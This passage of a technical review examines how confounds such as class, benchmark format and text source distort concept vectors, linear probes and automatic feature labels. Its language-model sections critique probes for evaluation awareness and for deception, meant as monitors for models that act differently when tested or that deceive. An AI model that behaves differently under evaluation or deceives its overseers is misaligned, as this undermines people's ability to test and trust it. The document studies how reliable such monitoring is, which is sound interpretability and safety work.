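### Fitting the vector inside one class

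The simplest remedy is to take all the examples, positive and negative, from one class. If every photograph shows a zebra, the species terms in the formula for $v$ cancel and only $p$ is left. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, do this to find the direction of an unwanted cue, such as a watermark, and correct a classifier that relies on it. They also say that both groups of examples should be representative of the class, since other cues that vary within it, such as close-ups, can still get into the vector.

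Comparing striped and unstriped animals within one species gives a noisier vector when one group is small. Schnoor and colleagues show that a difference of means has covariance $\Sigma_1/n_1 + \Sigma_2/n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of examples in the two groups and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariances of their activations. If both groups are about equally spread out, 980 striped and 20 unstriped zebras give a vector with nearly thirteen times the variance that 500 of each would give. Averaging the vectors from several species reduces the noise. Researchers can also check whether a vector fitted on zebras separates photographs of striped and unstriped tigers.

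Fitting the vector requires a class that contains examples both with and without the concept. CUB's class-level labels provide no such class, because they give every image in a class the same concept labels. This failure is at least obvious, while the other remedies can fail and still return a result that looks normal.

### Pattern-based vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, object to using a classifier's weights as a concept vector, even when the examples are good. A classifier finds the direction that best separates two groups, which may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose stripes raise only the first of two neurons, while bright light raises both equally. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second neuron's activation from the first's, which cancels the effect of light. This gives weights of $(1,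 -1)$, but adding stripes to a picture moves the activations along $(1, 0)$.

Their pattern-based vector reverses the regression. It predicts the activations $a$ from the concept label $t$, where an ordinary probe predicts the label from the activations:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}.$$

For a yes/no label, this is proportional to the difference between the two groups' mean activations. In the example, it points along $(1, 0)$ if the light is equally bright on average in both groups.

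Pahde and colleagues tested this on images to which they could add a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. They found the true direction by comparing the activations for the same image with and without the timestamp. In three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, the pattern-based vectors were always closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were, although the weights separated the two groups better. So choosing a concept vector by how accurately it separates the groups can favour the wrong one.

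Unlike light, species does not average out. The vector in the four-animal calculation above is a pattern-based vector, and it contains large species terms. Delzer and Bender make the same point and also fit their pattern-based vectors within one class. If each class either always or never has the concept, the method returns the difference between two groups of classes, and nothing in the result reveals the problem. The two kinds of vector are also related. Schnoor and colleagues show that, with equally many examples in each group, the weights of a ridge classifier (a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights) approach the direction of the pattern-based vector as the penalty grows.

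### Making correlated vectors perpendicular

Another approach is to fit a vector for each concept and then separate the vectors. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator along the "necktie" vector also added facial hair. The researchers push such vectors towards right angles without retraining the network.

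This idea works less well the more similar the two vectors are. If two vectors of length one have cosine $c$, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has length $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. This is 0.44 for a cosine of 0.9 and 0.14 for 0.99, and the shorter the remaining part, the more of it is sampling noise. Nicolson and colleagues also made a version of their shapes data in which red and triangle only ever occurred together. The "red" and "triangle" vectors were then almost as similar as two fits of the same concept, which leaves almost nothing to separate. When the class determines the concept, removing the class directions from a difference of means leaves nothing, because that difference is a weighted sum of class means.

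Forcing concept vectors to be perpendicular can also erase a relation that the network may have learned. In the same experiments, vectors for different colours pointed partly away from each other because each shape had only one colour, so the "red" vector also represented "not blue" and "not green".

### ICON: dividing the variance among all concepts at once

Rane and colleagues proposed ICON in August 2026. It analyses all the concepts together and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. The user makes a table $C$ with one row per input and one column per concept, plus columns for the outcome, which in a classifier are the classes. Let $H$ be the table of activations for the same inputs. ICON then works in three steps:

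1. Find a direction $u$ in activation space and a weighted mixture $w$ of the columns of $C$ that vary together as much as possible. In symbols, maximise $\operatorname{Cov}(Hu, Cw)$ with $u$ and $w$ of length one.
2. Subtract what this pair accounts for and look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two tables.
3. Within each pair, rank the columns by their squared weights. The top column gets credit for all the variance it can explain, and each later column only for what it adds.

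The importance of concept $k$ is its credit summed over the $m$ pairs:

$$\operatorname{Imp}(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2\, \Delta SS_{i,k}}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}.$$

Here $\Delta SS_{i,k}$ is the variance that concept $k$ adds in pair $i$, and $\gamma_i$ describes how strongly that pair appears in each neuron. The importances and the unexplained share always add up to 1.

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images, where they knew the right answer. Of their 100 concepts, 85 had no effect on the images, but many of these correlated with concepts that did. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure had slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance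 of irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times with linear probes and by at most a fifth with ICON.

In a test resembling the 2022 experiment, Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope lens, then pasted a lens into some of the melanoma images used for the analysis. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's share under the linear probe rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. Under ICON, its share stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

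At a correlation of 0.94, ICON's low figure is partly a result of the method itself, which assigns most of the shared variance to whichever column ranks higher, here presumably melanoma. Rane and colleagues also ran a more convincing companion test. They trained ten classifiers with the lens in 0 to 90% of the melanoma images, then analysed them all on the same data, where the correlation was only 0.30. Across these classifiers, ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43%.

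They also applied ICON to a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They found that the network's output mostly followed the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports that reading.

ICON does not separate a concept from a class when the two always occur together. Two columns that always agree share all their variance, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that assigning that variance to the higher-ranked column is a convention. The convention can favour a concept that only stands in for class. Suppose all zebra and tiger photographs show stripes, no horse or lion photographs do, and the layer has collapsed to four equally spaced points, one for each species. A "striped" column matches the split between the two pairs of species perfectly,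 while each species column has a correlation of only 0.58 with that split. "Striped" therefore ranks first and gets a third of the layer's variance, even though the network only recognises species. A "hoofed" column in its place would also get a third.

For this reason, ICON's results need a follow-up test on data in which the concept and the outcome are unrelated. Rane and colleagues tried this with a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. The linear probe had ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, while ICON gave it almost no importance. To test whether the network used employment status as a stand-in for age, they needed employed and retired people in every age group, but the youngest groups contained no retired people.

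## Do probes of language models detect a property or a type of text?

Researchers who probe a language model for a property such as deceptive intent need texts with and without it, and they often take the two groups from different collections. The collection then has the same effect as the species in the animal photographs. For example, exam questions and chat messages differ in layout, vocabulary and length, and a probe can use any of these differences to predict the label correctly.

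In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks (standard test sets). They labeled all questions from LogiQA 2.0 as deductive reasoning, those from ARC-Challenge as inductive, and those from αNLI as abductive, which means choosing the best explanation. In one late layer, a probe for the type of reasoning was 100% accurate on held-out questions. A probe for the benchmark was also 100% accurate, but this adds no evidence, because both probes had the same labels under different names.

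Sahoo and colleagues then used a linear model to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing would give 33.3%, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation. However, accuracy would have fallen in the same way if the model did represent deduction, because all the deductive questions came from one benchmark. They acknowledge that they may have removed real signal. For future work, they suggest probing for kinds of reasoning within LogiQA alone, which would be a better test because the format would stay the same.

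### Evaluation awareness in a two-by-two design

A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell a test from ordinary use. A model that notices a test may behave differently during it, which would make the results a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Much of the evidence for evaluation awareness comes from probes that separate benchmark prompts from the kind of messages people send to chatbots. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined whether such a probe responds to the context (test or ordinary use) or to the format (benchmark template or free-form text).

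The design has four groups of prompts, one for each combination of purpose (test or ordinary use) and style (benchmark or casual). For ordinary use, Devbunova took the first message of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The median message had 113 characters, against 248 for the benchmark questions, so Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew equally many messages from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts per group. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems. For casual test prompts, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark on conversation.

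The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
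| MuTual opening lines | evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | deployment | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages, rewritten | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Averaged equally over the four groups, the standard probe's accuracy is 51%, which is about chance. Its predictions match the format almost perfectly. Results at other layers were similar.

When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone but left them as free-form text, the probe classified almost none of them as "evaluation", so it was not responding to formal language. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites contained answers by mistake. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation", so the leaked answers had made the effect look smaller.

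### Does the paired probe detect the context?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, but the design does not separate context from source. All the deployment text comes from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation text does, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT material would be right every time. Rewriting may not prevent this, since a rewritten message keeps its topic and gains DeepSeek's phrasing. Devbunova's test cannot rule it out, because it used a random fifth of the same data, which contains the same sources. The length matching covered only two of the four groups, and the MuTual lines are shorter than the rest.

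The 100% for MuTual is the most suspicious figure. Each prompt is the first line of a dialogue, without the benchmark's question about it. A reader usually couldn't tell that such a line came from a test. A probe that labels them all "evaluation" has probably learned what MuTual lines look like. Devbunova describes these prompts as an approximation and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

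A ShareGPT message rewritten as a question with four lettered options looks like a test whatever its origin, so calling it "evaluation" is not obviously a mistake. The criticism of the standard probe still holds, because its output followed the template whether or not the text came from a benchmark.

Testing on a held-out source would help to show what the paired probe learned, just as held-out species do for a stripe probe. Devbunova ran a similar test on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Both probes classified 0% of them as "evaluation". Devbunova warns against using the probes as general safety monitors for this reason, but the result also means that the paired probe was wrong about every prompt from a new evaluation source. These prompts are hard to classify, though, because a plain harmful request could also come from a real user. A fuller test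 would add deployment messages from a new collection and check whether the probe at least ranks the two groups correctly. It would also need a second deployment source in training, so that the deployment examples did not all come from ShareGPT.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports results for probes on the same Llama model, trained on 28 datasets and tested on a 29th, with each dataset left out in turn. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Only seven of the 29 datasets contained both labels, so for the other 22, recognising the dataset was enough to get the label right in cross-validation. Part of the spread across held-out datasets may come from the classification cutoff, though, because a small shift in scores can move accuracy on a single-label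 dataset from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

### Later studies of evaluation awareness

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 open models to classify Devbunova's prompts themselves. The best AUC was 0.622, from one of the smallest models, with a billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, although it had reached 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. So the paired probe is right about 98% of the time on activations from a model whose own answers are no better than guesses. The simpler explanation is that the probe detects the source of the text, which the model wasn't asked about, but the model may also represent the context and fail to use it when asked.

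Probes trained on other data did only slightly better than the models. Nayan and colleagues tested such probes on ten Gemma models and got AUCs between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer. But they chose that layer from 25 to 47 candidates by its score on the same prompts, which favours layers that score well by chance. The AUC averaged over all layers and models was about 0.51.

They also report a much higher figure, an AUC of at least 0.98, which they interpret as evidence of a representation that does not depend on format. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with questions from SAD, a test of situational awareness, half of them evaluation-like and half deployment-like. When they altered held-out questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUC stayed at that level. The alterations only added text before or after the question, such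 as a demand for a particular output format or a statement that the assistant was undergoing testing, so the probe could still use the cues in the question itself. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the two group means, stayed near chance on the same data.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) avoided the source problem in training by building their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". The direction was therefore not derived from a difference between two text collections, though it may still happen to align with one. In six open models, it separated messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. At several other layers it did worse than chance, especially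 in the Olmo models. The test again had only one source of deployment text, so the result does not distinguish detecting evaluation from detecting text that resembles MASK.

Heidari and colleagues also tested whether, within MASK, where the source is constant, models mentioned being tested more often on prompts with more evaluation-like scores. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the strongest correlation was weaker than one from random directions. This is only weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

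### Deception probes on sarcasm and recited lines

Lies in research datasets often come with role-play, high stakes and false statements, so a deception probe might detect any of these instead of deception. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) produced texts that share these features but are not meant to mislead anyone, and tested two probes on them. Any text the probes flagged as deceptive was therefore a false positive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published both probes in 2025 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was trained on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

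Both probes flagged 87 to 100% of the texts in four groups: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements and recited lines. In one recital, the model plays a student rehearsing a scene and repeats a line about a grandmother's surgery. When the task was to paraphrase a lie or translate it into Spanish, the probes flagged less than 36% of the responses. The model often added an ordinary explanation to these responses, which may have lowered the rates because Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole response.

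They also had the model speak as a medieval peasant who holds false beliefs. The role-play probe flagged 96% of these answers and the instruction probe only 4%, so the instruction probe does not respond to every false statement. Its results are consistent with detecting an instruction to say something untrue. The game openly requires this and the recital describes the student's excuse as fabricated, whereas the peasant only has to say what he believes. The rates for an alien persona were also below 36%, but these are harder to interpret because some of the alien's answers were true, such as naming Russia as the largest country.

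A stricter cutoff would reduce all these rates but miss more lies. Also, the instruction probe was trained on unfinished statements, so applying it to whole responses may have raised some of its scores. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes. Even so, anyone using them to monitor a chatbot would get an alarm for nearly every sarcastic remark.

### Do instruction pairs capture intent?

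*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) argues that instruction-pair probes do detect the intent to deceive. Such a probe learns from two copies of the same statement, one preceded by an instruction telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other by an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers leave out the activations for the end of the statement, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" without the word that would make it true or false. This design removes topic and format as cues much more thoroughly than a comparison between two collections of text.

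Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens, then tested them on other deception data. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC in Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and 4.5%. They conclude that the probes learn patterns of intent, which the instructions set, rather than patterns in the facts.

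These figures do not distinguish intent from instruction. A probe that only recognised an instruction to say something false would also depend heavily on the instructions and hardly at all on the facts. The researchers supply the same words in both cases, so the model never decides to deceive during training. The shares also depend on how much each factor varied. The instructions ranged from telling a white lie to inventing sources, while the training texts were all statements of fact.

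The standard instruction-pair probe's errors are more informative. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions to protect the company's reputation even if that meant leaving things out. The question was whether Boeing had known about a software problem before the 737 MAX crashes. On MASK questions about well-known facts, the probe's AUC was 0.374, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, its score depends more on whether an answer suits the role than on whether the model means to mislead.

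Probes trained with more specific instructions did better, and the best AUC on those MASK questions rose to 0.697 with instructions about giving a convenient answer under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues also generated examples of 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of them. But they produced the deceptive examples by telling the model to deceive, in different words from those used in training, so a probe that detects instructions to deceive would also pass this test. Stronger support comes from probes trained on instructions to joke, play a role or protect privacy. Their scores clustered separately from those of the deception probes, so the deception probes probably respond to something more specific than an unusual instruction.

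The choice of dataset also affects how well a probe scores. Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe on each of ten deception datasets, and nine of the probes had an AUC of at least 0.993. The standard instruction-pair probe, which was not trained on any of these datasets, averaged 0.689. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

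Format cannot explain every success of these probes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared false and honest denials of a hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure. Its probes separated the two with AUCs of 0.904 to 0.997 for five of eight specially trained models.

### When one number stands in for another

Numerical attributes can also stand in for each other. Someone's birth year gives a good idea of when they started work, so a probe for "start of career" might succeed by detecting the birth year. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, asked Llama and Qwen models about people and places, and trained probes to predict the correct answers from the activations at the end of each question. The career-start probe predicted birth years better than the birth-year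 probe did.

To separate the two attributes, they used partial correlation. It measures how closely a prediction $\hat{Y}$ follows an attribute $Y$ after allowing for a second attribute $Z$:

$$r(\hat{Y}, Y \mid Z) = \frac{r(\hat{Y}, Y) - r(\hat{Y}, Z)\, r(Y, Z)}{\sqrt{\big(1 - r(\hat{Y}, Z)^2\big)\big(1 - r(Y, Z)^2\big)}}.$$

For example, suppose a probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with the year people's careers started and 0.92 with their birth year, and that the two years have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. After allowing for birth year, the correlation with career start falls from 0.90 to 0.21, while the correlation with birth year after allowing for career start is 0.48. Allowing for birth year is like testing a stripe probe only on zebras. The exceptions here are people who started work unusually early or late.

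In Llama 3.1 8B, the career-start probe's correlation with career start was below 0.2 after controlling for birth year, but its correlation with birth year stayed above 0.4 after controlling for career start. The birth-year probe did better, correlating above 0.3 with birth year and below 0.2 with career start with the same controls. The pattern was milder for area and population. The population probe mostly tracked population, while the area probe tracked both.

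Takagi and colleagues measured how well the career-start probe predicted birth years by applying it to questions about birth year, so the probe might simply track the size of whatever number answers the question. To check the effect of the question, they also gave the models only the name of the person or place. The average correlation across different attributes fell from 0.25 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B, so most of the overlap was there without any question.

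## Do automatic labels say what a neuron or dictionary feature responds to?

Automatic labelling starts with a neuron or dictionary feature and then looks for a concept that describes it, whereas training a probe starts with a chosen concept. One language model writes a label from the ten or twenty inputs that activate the neuron or feature most strongly, and a second model tests the label by using it to predict activations on new inputs.

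Some tests take less computation than predicting an activation for every word. In detection, the second model only decides which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the model decides whether those words activated the feature. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the second model is itself opaque, so a high score may come as much from its skill at matching patterns as from the label.

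These tests all measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active. A label that is a proxy for a class can predict this without naming what the feature responds to.

### Why the strongest examples leave the label open

Suppose the twenty photographs that most strongly activate a feature all show gulls with white heads and hooked bills, with the sea behind them. The labels "gull", "white head", "hooked bill" and "sea" then fit the photographs equally well. A language model has to pick one, but it can't tell from these photographs which one the feature responds to.

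Scoring could settle the matter, but only if the test includes the right negative examples, meaning inputs that do not activate the feature. Suppose half of the test photographs activate it and the second model always applies the label correctly. The expected accuracy of a label $L$ is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(L \text{ fits} \mid \text{active}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[1 - P(L \text{ fits} \mid \text{inactive})\big].$$

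If the feature detects gulls, the label "gull" scores 1, and "white head" scores 0.975 if 5% of the other photographs show a white head. With twenty random negatives, there is a 36% chance that none shows a white head, in which case the two labels tie. So almost any trait that gulls share will score well against random photographs if it is rare in other photographs.

Harder negatives help distinguish the labels. A Laysan albatross at sea has a white head, a hooked bill and water behind it, but it is not a gull. If all the negatives were albatrosses like this, "gull" would still score 1 and the other three labels would drop to 0.5. Unusual gulls also help, such as a young herring gull, which is mottled brown, standing in a car park. If the feature is active for that gull, "white head" and "sea" are probably wrong.

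A label based only on a feature's strongest activations can be too narrow. A feature could detect hooked bills and still have only gulls in its top twenty images, perhaps because photographers get closer to gulls and the bill fills more of the picture. Albatrosses and cormorants, which also have hooked bills, would activate it more weakly. A label based on the top twenty would be "gull", and a test that took its positive examples from the same activation range would confirm it.

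### Two features from a bird dataset

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CUB photographs, using activations from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. They examined two features closely, and describe feature 511 as responding to gull-like birds and feature 3067 to a white throat with dark eyes across unrelated species. The table lists the nine species in which each feature is active most often, usually out of 30 photographs per species.

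| Feature 511 | Share active | Feature 3067 | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western gull | 97% | Ringed kingfisher | 60% |
| Glaucous-winged gull | 97% | White-breasted kingfisher | 40% |
| Heermann's gull | 93% | Belted kingfisher | 30% |
| California gull | 90% | Scissor-tailed flycatcher | 23% |
| Herring gull | 83% | Green kingfisher | 17% |
| Ivory gull | 77% | Laysan albatross | 13% |
| Mallard | 77% | Pelagic cormorant | 13% |
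| Least tern | 77% | Frigatebird | 10% |
| Red-legged kittiwake | 74% | Boat-tailed grackle | 10% |

Grey-and-white plumage is a poor label for feature 511, although a labelling program could easily have chosen it because the strongest examples share a grey upper part and a white underpart. The feature is also active for most photographs of Heermann's gull, which has a grey belly, and the ivory gull, which has a white back. "Water behind the bird" is another poor label, because the feature is active for only 10% of photographs of red-breasted mergansers, ducks that spend most of their time on water. "Gull-like bird" is the best of these labels, but it does not explain the feature's response to mallards.

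The case for feature 3067 as an attribute detector rests on its spread over classes. A kingfisher, a flycatcher and an albatross have little in common apart from a few visible features, so a feature that is active for all of them is less likely to follow a class. The idea is sound, but one can make the test more precise. Let $q_k$ be the share of photographs of species $k$ that show the concept. If a feature detects the concept and ignores the species, its rate of activity in species $k$ should be

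$$r_k = f + (s - f)\,q_k,$$

where $s$ is its rate on photographs with the concept and $f$ its rate on those without. Two species that show the concept equally often should therefore have about the same rate.

Feature 3067 does poorly on this test. CUB includes the white-throated sparrow and the pied kingfisher, which both have white throats and dark eyes, but the feature is active in at most 10% of the photographs of either. The rate is slightly higher for pelagic cormorants, which are dark all over, but it comes from only four photographs and could be noise. The low rate for sparrows is harder to dismiss. Perhaps the feature activates only when the bird also has a large head or perches like a kingfisher.

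The spread of a feature's activity across species can also mislead. Four of the top five species for feature 3067 are kingfishers, so much of its activity could come from a weak kingfisher detector. By species count, feature 511 has the wider spread. It is active in at least 70% of the photographs for each of ten species, while feature 3067 reaches 30% for only three, all kingfishers. Any detector for a group of related species will cover many classes, and a feature that is active at random will cover even more.

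How often a feature is active within a species can also help show what it detects. Feature 3067 is active for 18 of the 30 ringed kingfishers, so someone could check whether those 18 photographs show the throat better than the other 12. Feature 511 is active for 29 of 30 Western gulls, and one exception is too few to learn much from. An intermediate rate does not prove that a feature detects an attribute. This autoencoder keeps only the 64 largest entries for each photograph, so a kingfisher detector would be inactive whenever 64 other features were stronger.

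### Scores that favour class features

Researchers who compare whole dictionaries can't inspect thousands of features by hand, so they use summary scores. Some of these scores are higher when features follow classes.

One such score is label purity, which is the share of a feature's $N$ most activating images that have the most common dataset label among them, averaged over all features. If the labels are zebra, tiger, horse and lion, a perfect zebra detector has a purity of 1, while a perfect stripe detector has a purity of about 0.5 because its top images are half zebras and half tigers. If the labels were "striped" and "plain", both detectors would score 1.

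*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) presents a method that trains one dictionary for several models at once, and uses purity to compare it with an earlier method, USAE. The labels came from Open Images, a large dataset in which an image can have several labels, many of them for types of object. For CLIP's image activations, purity over the top ten images was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.60 for USAE. SPARC's purity fell to 0.64 over the top hundred images and 0.53 over all images, so judging features by their strongest examples overstates their coherence.

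Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues note that the Open Images labels are incomplete and may not match what the features represent. They also note that high purity does not imply a perfect concept neuron and low purity does not rule one out. They therefore use purity mainly to compare the two methods under the same labels. This comparison accounts for missing labels, which affect both methods alike, but not for the bias toward class features, because a method that learns more of them would still score higher.

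Another common test measures how well a single feature picks out one class from all the others. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran it on six image classification datasets, choosing the best feature for each class and then the best five. They measured average precision, which is high when the feature ranks images of the class above the others. With one feature per class and CLIP activations, seven kinds of dictionary scored between 0.24 and 0.52.

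In the animal example, a zebra detector gets a perfect score for the class "zebra", while a stripe detector gets only about 0.5 because it ranks tigers as highly as zebras. Allowing several features makes the test fairer to concepts, since "striped" and "hoofed" together pick out zebras. This may partly explain why the dictionary that scored 0.24 with one feature reached 0.50 with five. The test was reasonable for Choi and colleagues' purpose, which was to check that a new training method had not scattered class information over many features. But it is misleading as a measure of whether features detect concepts, because it scores class detectors above concept detectors.

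The same work gives an example of what such a test can hide. A small dictionary had one feature for golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, six features pointed in similar directions, and their strongest images suggested narrower names, such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. All six are still associated with retrievers, so the "tail" feature might respond only to retriever tails rather than to tails in general. Testing it on pictures of other dogs' tails would help to tell.

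### Class names as ground truth

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses dictionary features to find biases in image datasets. For example, about 75% of the ImageNet pictures labelled as leatherback sea turtles show them on a beach. GPT-4o names each feature from the images that activate it most, with the activating regions marked. Choi and Lim wanted to check that a feature's activation reflects how strongly a concept is present, but their six datasets record only whether it is present. They therefore used CLIP's similarity between an image and the text of its class label as a substitute for ground truth. The correlation between this similarity and the features' activations averaged 0.71 across the datasets.

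For a texture dataset, this text names a concept, such as "dotted", but for an object dataset it names the class, so a feature can score well by tracking the class. The features and the supposed ground truth also both come from CLIP, so they can share a mistake. If CLIP gives beach pictures a higher similarity to the words "sea turtle" than it gives underwater pictures, a feature for sand will correlate with the supposed ground truth for turtles. Even without these problems, a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

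Choi and Lim have better evidence from human annotations. For each annotated attribute, they picked the best feature on training images and tested it on new ones. The average precision was 0.89 for objects, 0.83 for backgrounds and 0.57 for textures. The background result is the most useful here. It comes from Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto scenes of land or water, and a feature that followed only the type of bird would make mistakes on the pictures that show land birds over water.

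They also compared where the features are active in the picture with hand-drawn outlines of 150 kinds of thing. The average precision was 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the better of two methods based on the attention of vision-language models. Location can help to choose between labels. For example, a feature labelled "hooked bill" that is active over the water is probably mislabelled. However, each patch of a vision transformer also receives information from the rest of the image, so a feature that is active over the bill could still be a gull detector.

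Wrong names would have a limited effect on ConceptScope's own results. To test whether a feature belongs to a class, the method covers the region where the feature is active and measures how CLIP's similarity to the class name changes. This test doesn't use GPT-4o's descriptions. They matter when someone reads the list of biases and decides what to do about them.

### Label scores for untrained networks

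In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), which Feldhus and Kopf cover in their survey, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on versions with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label the features. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. If labels described what a network had learned, one would expect them to score much worse for the random networks, which had learned nothing.

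A network with random weights still gives a word the same starting vector each time it appears, and some of that information survives through the layers. A dictionary can therefore contain a feature for a single word, such as "river". The label "the word 'river'" is easy to write, correct, and predicts the feature's activations almost perfectly. But the pattern was already in the text, and the score doesn't measure whether training had anything to do with the feature.

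A random baseline is still worth reporting alongside an average label score, because it shows how much of the score comes from simple patterns in the input. As with probes, though, it can't identify a class proxy, because a feature that follows a class would normally also score higher than its random counterpart.

### What experts found when they checked the labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *DECODE*, a system that lets people check labels at scale. They used it on all 16,384 dictionary features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each described every feature. Each description got three scores: detection, fuzzing, and the similarity between its text and the texts that activate the feature. All three scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing. To avoid relying on the strongest examples, Kim and colleagues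 collected 20 texts per feature, five from each quarter of its activation range.

Three interpretability researchers then sorted the features into five categories. A feature could be well explained, or its descriptions could miss a pattern in the form of the words, or miss the context, such as the topic or tone. It could also be noisy, with no coherent pattern to describe, or belong to a pair of features that divide one concept arbitrarily. Each researcher spent about two hours making 138 to 168 judgements, and a classifier extended these to the remaining features.

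On this basis, 45 to 51% of the features were well explained and 43 to 46% were noisy. So most failures came from the dictionary, and better descriptions would not have fixed them. The exact shares are uncertain. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights all five categories equally, the classifiers' judgements scored 0.23 to 0.29, while the experts' scored 0.60 to 0.65.

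Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with a rule based only on scores. It recognised 84% of the well-explained features in the reference set but only 10% of the noisy ones, and it passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The experts' sessions, including the classifiers' judgements, caught 67 to 87% of the noisy features. The rule failed partly because it accepted features with an average score above 0.35, which is lower than guessing would score. The researchers had chosen this cutoff before inspection to divide the features roughly in half. A stricter cutoff would pass fewer noisy features but also reject more good ones.

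Two of the experts largely ignored the scores. The third looked at them to confirm a judgement but never changed one because of them. Reading the descriptions before the examples did influence this expert. For one feature described as "missing", the expert found few matches and rejected the label, but later noticed that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted".

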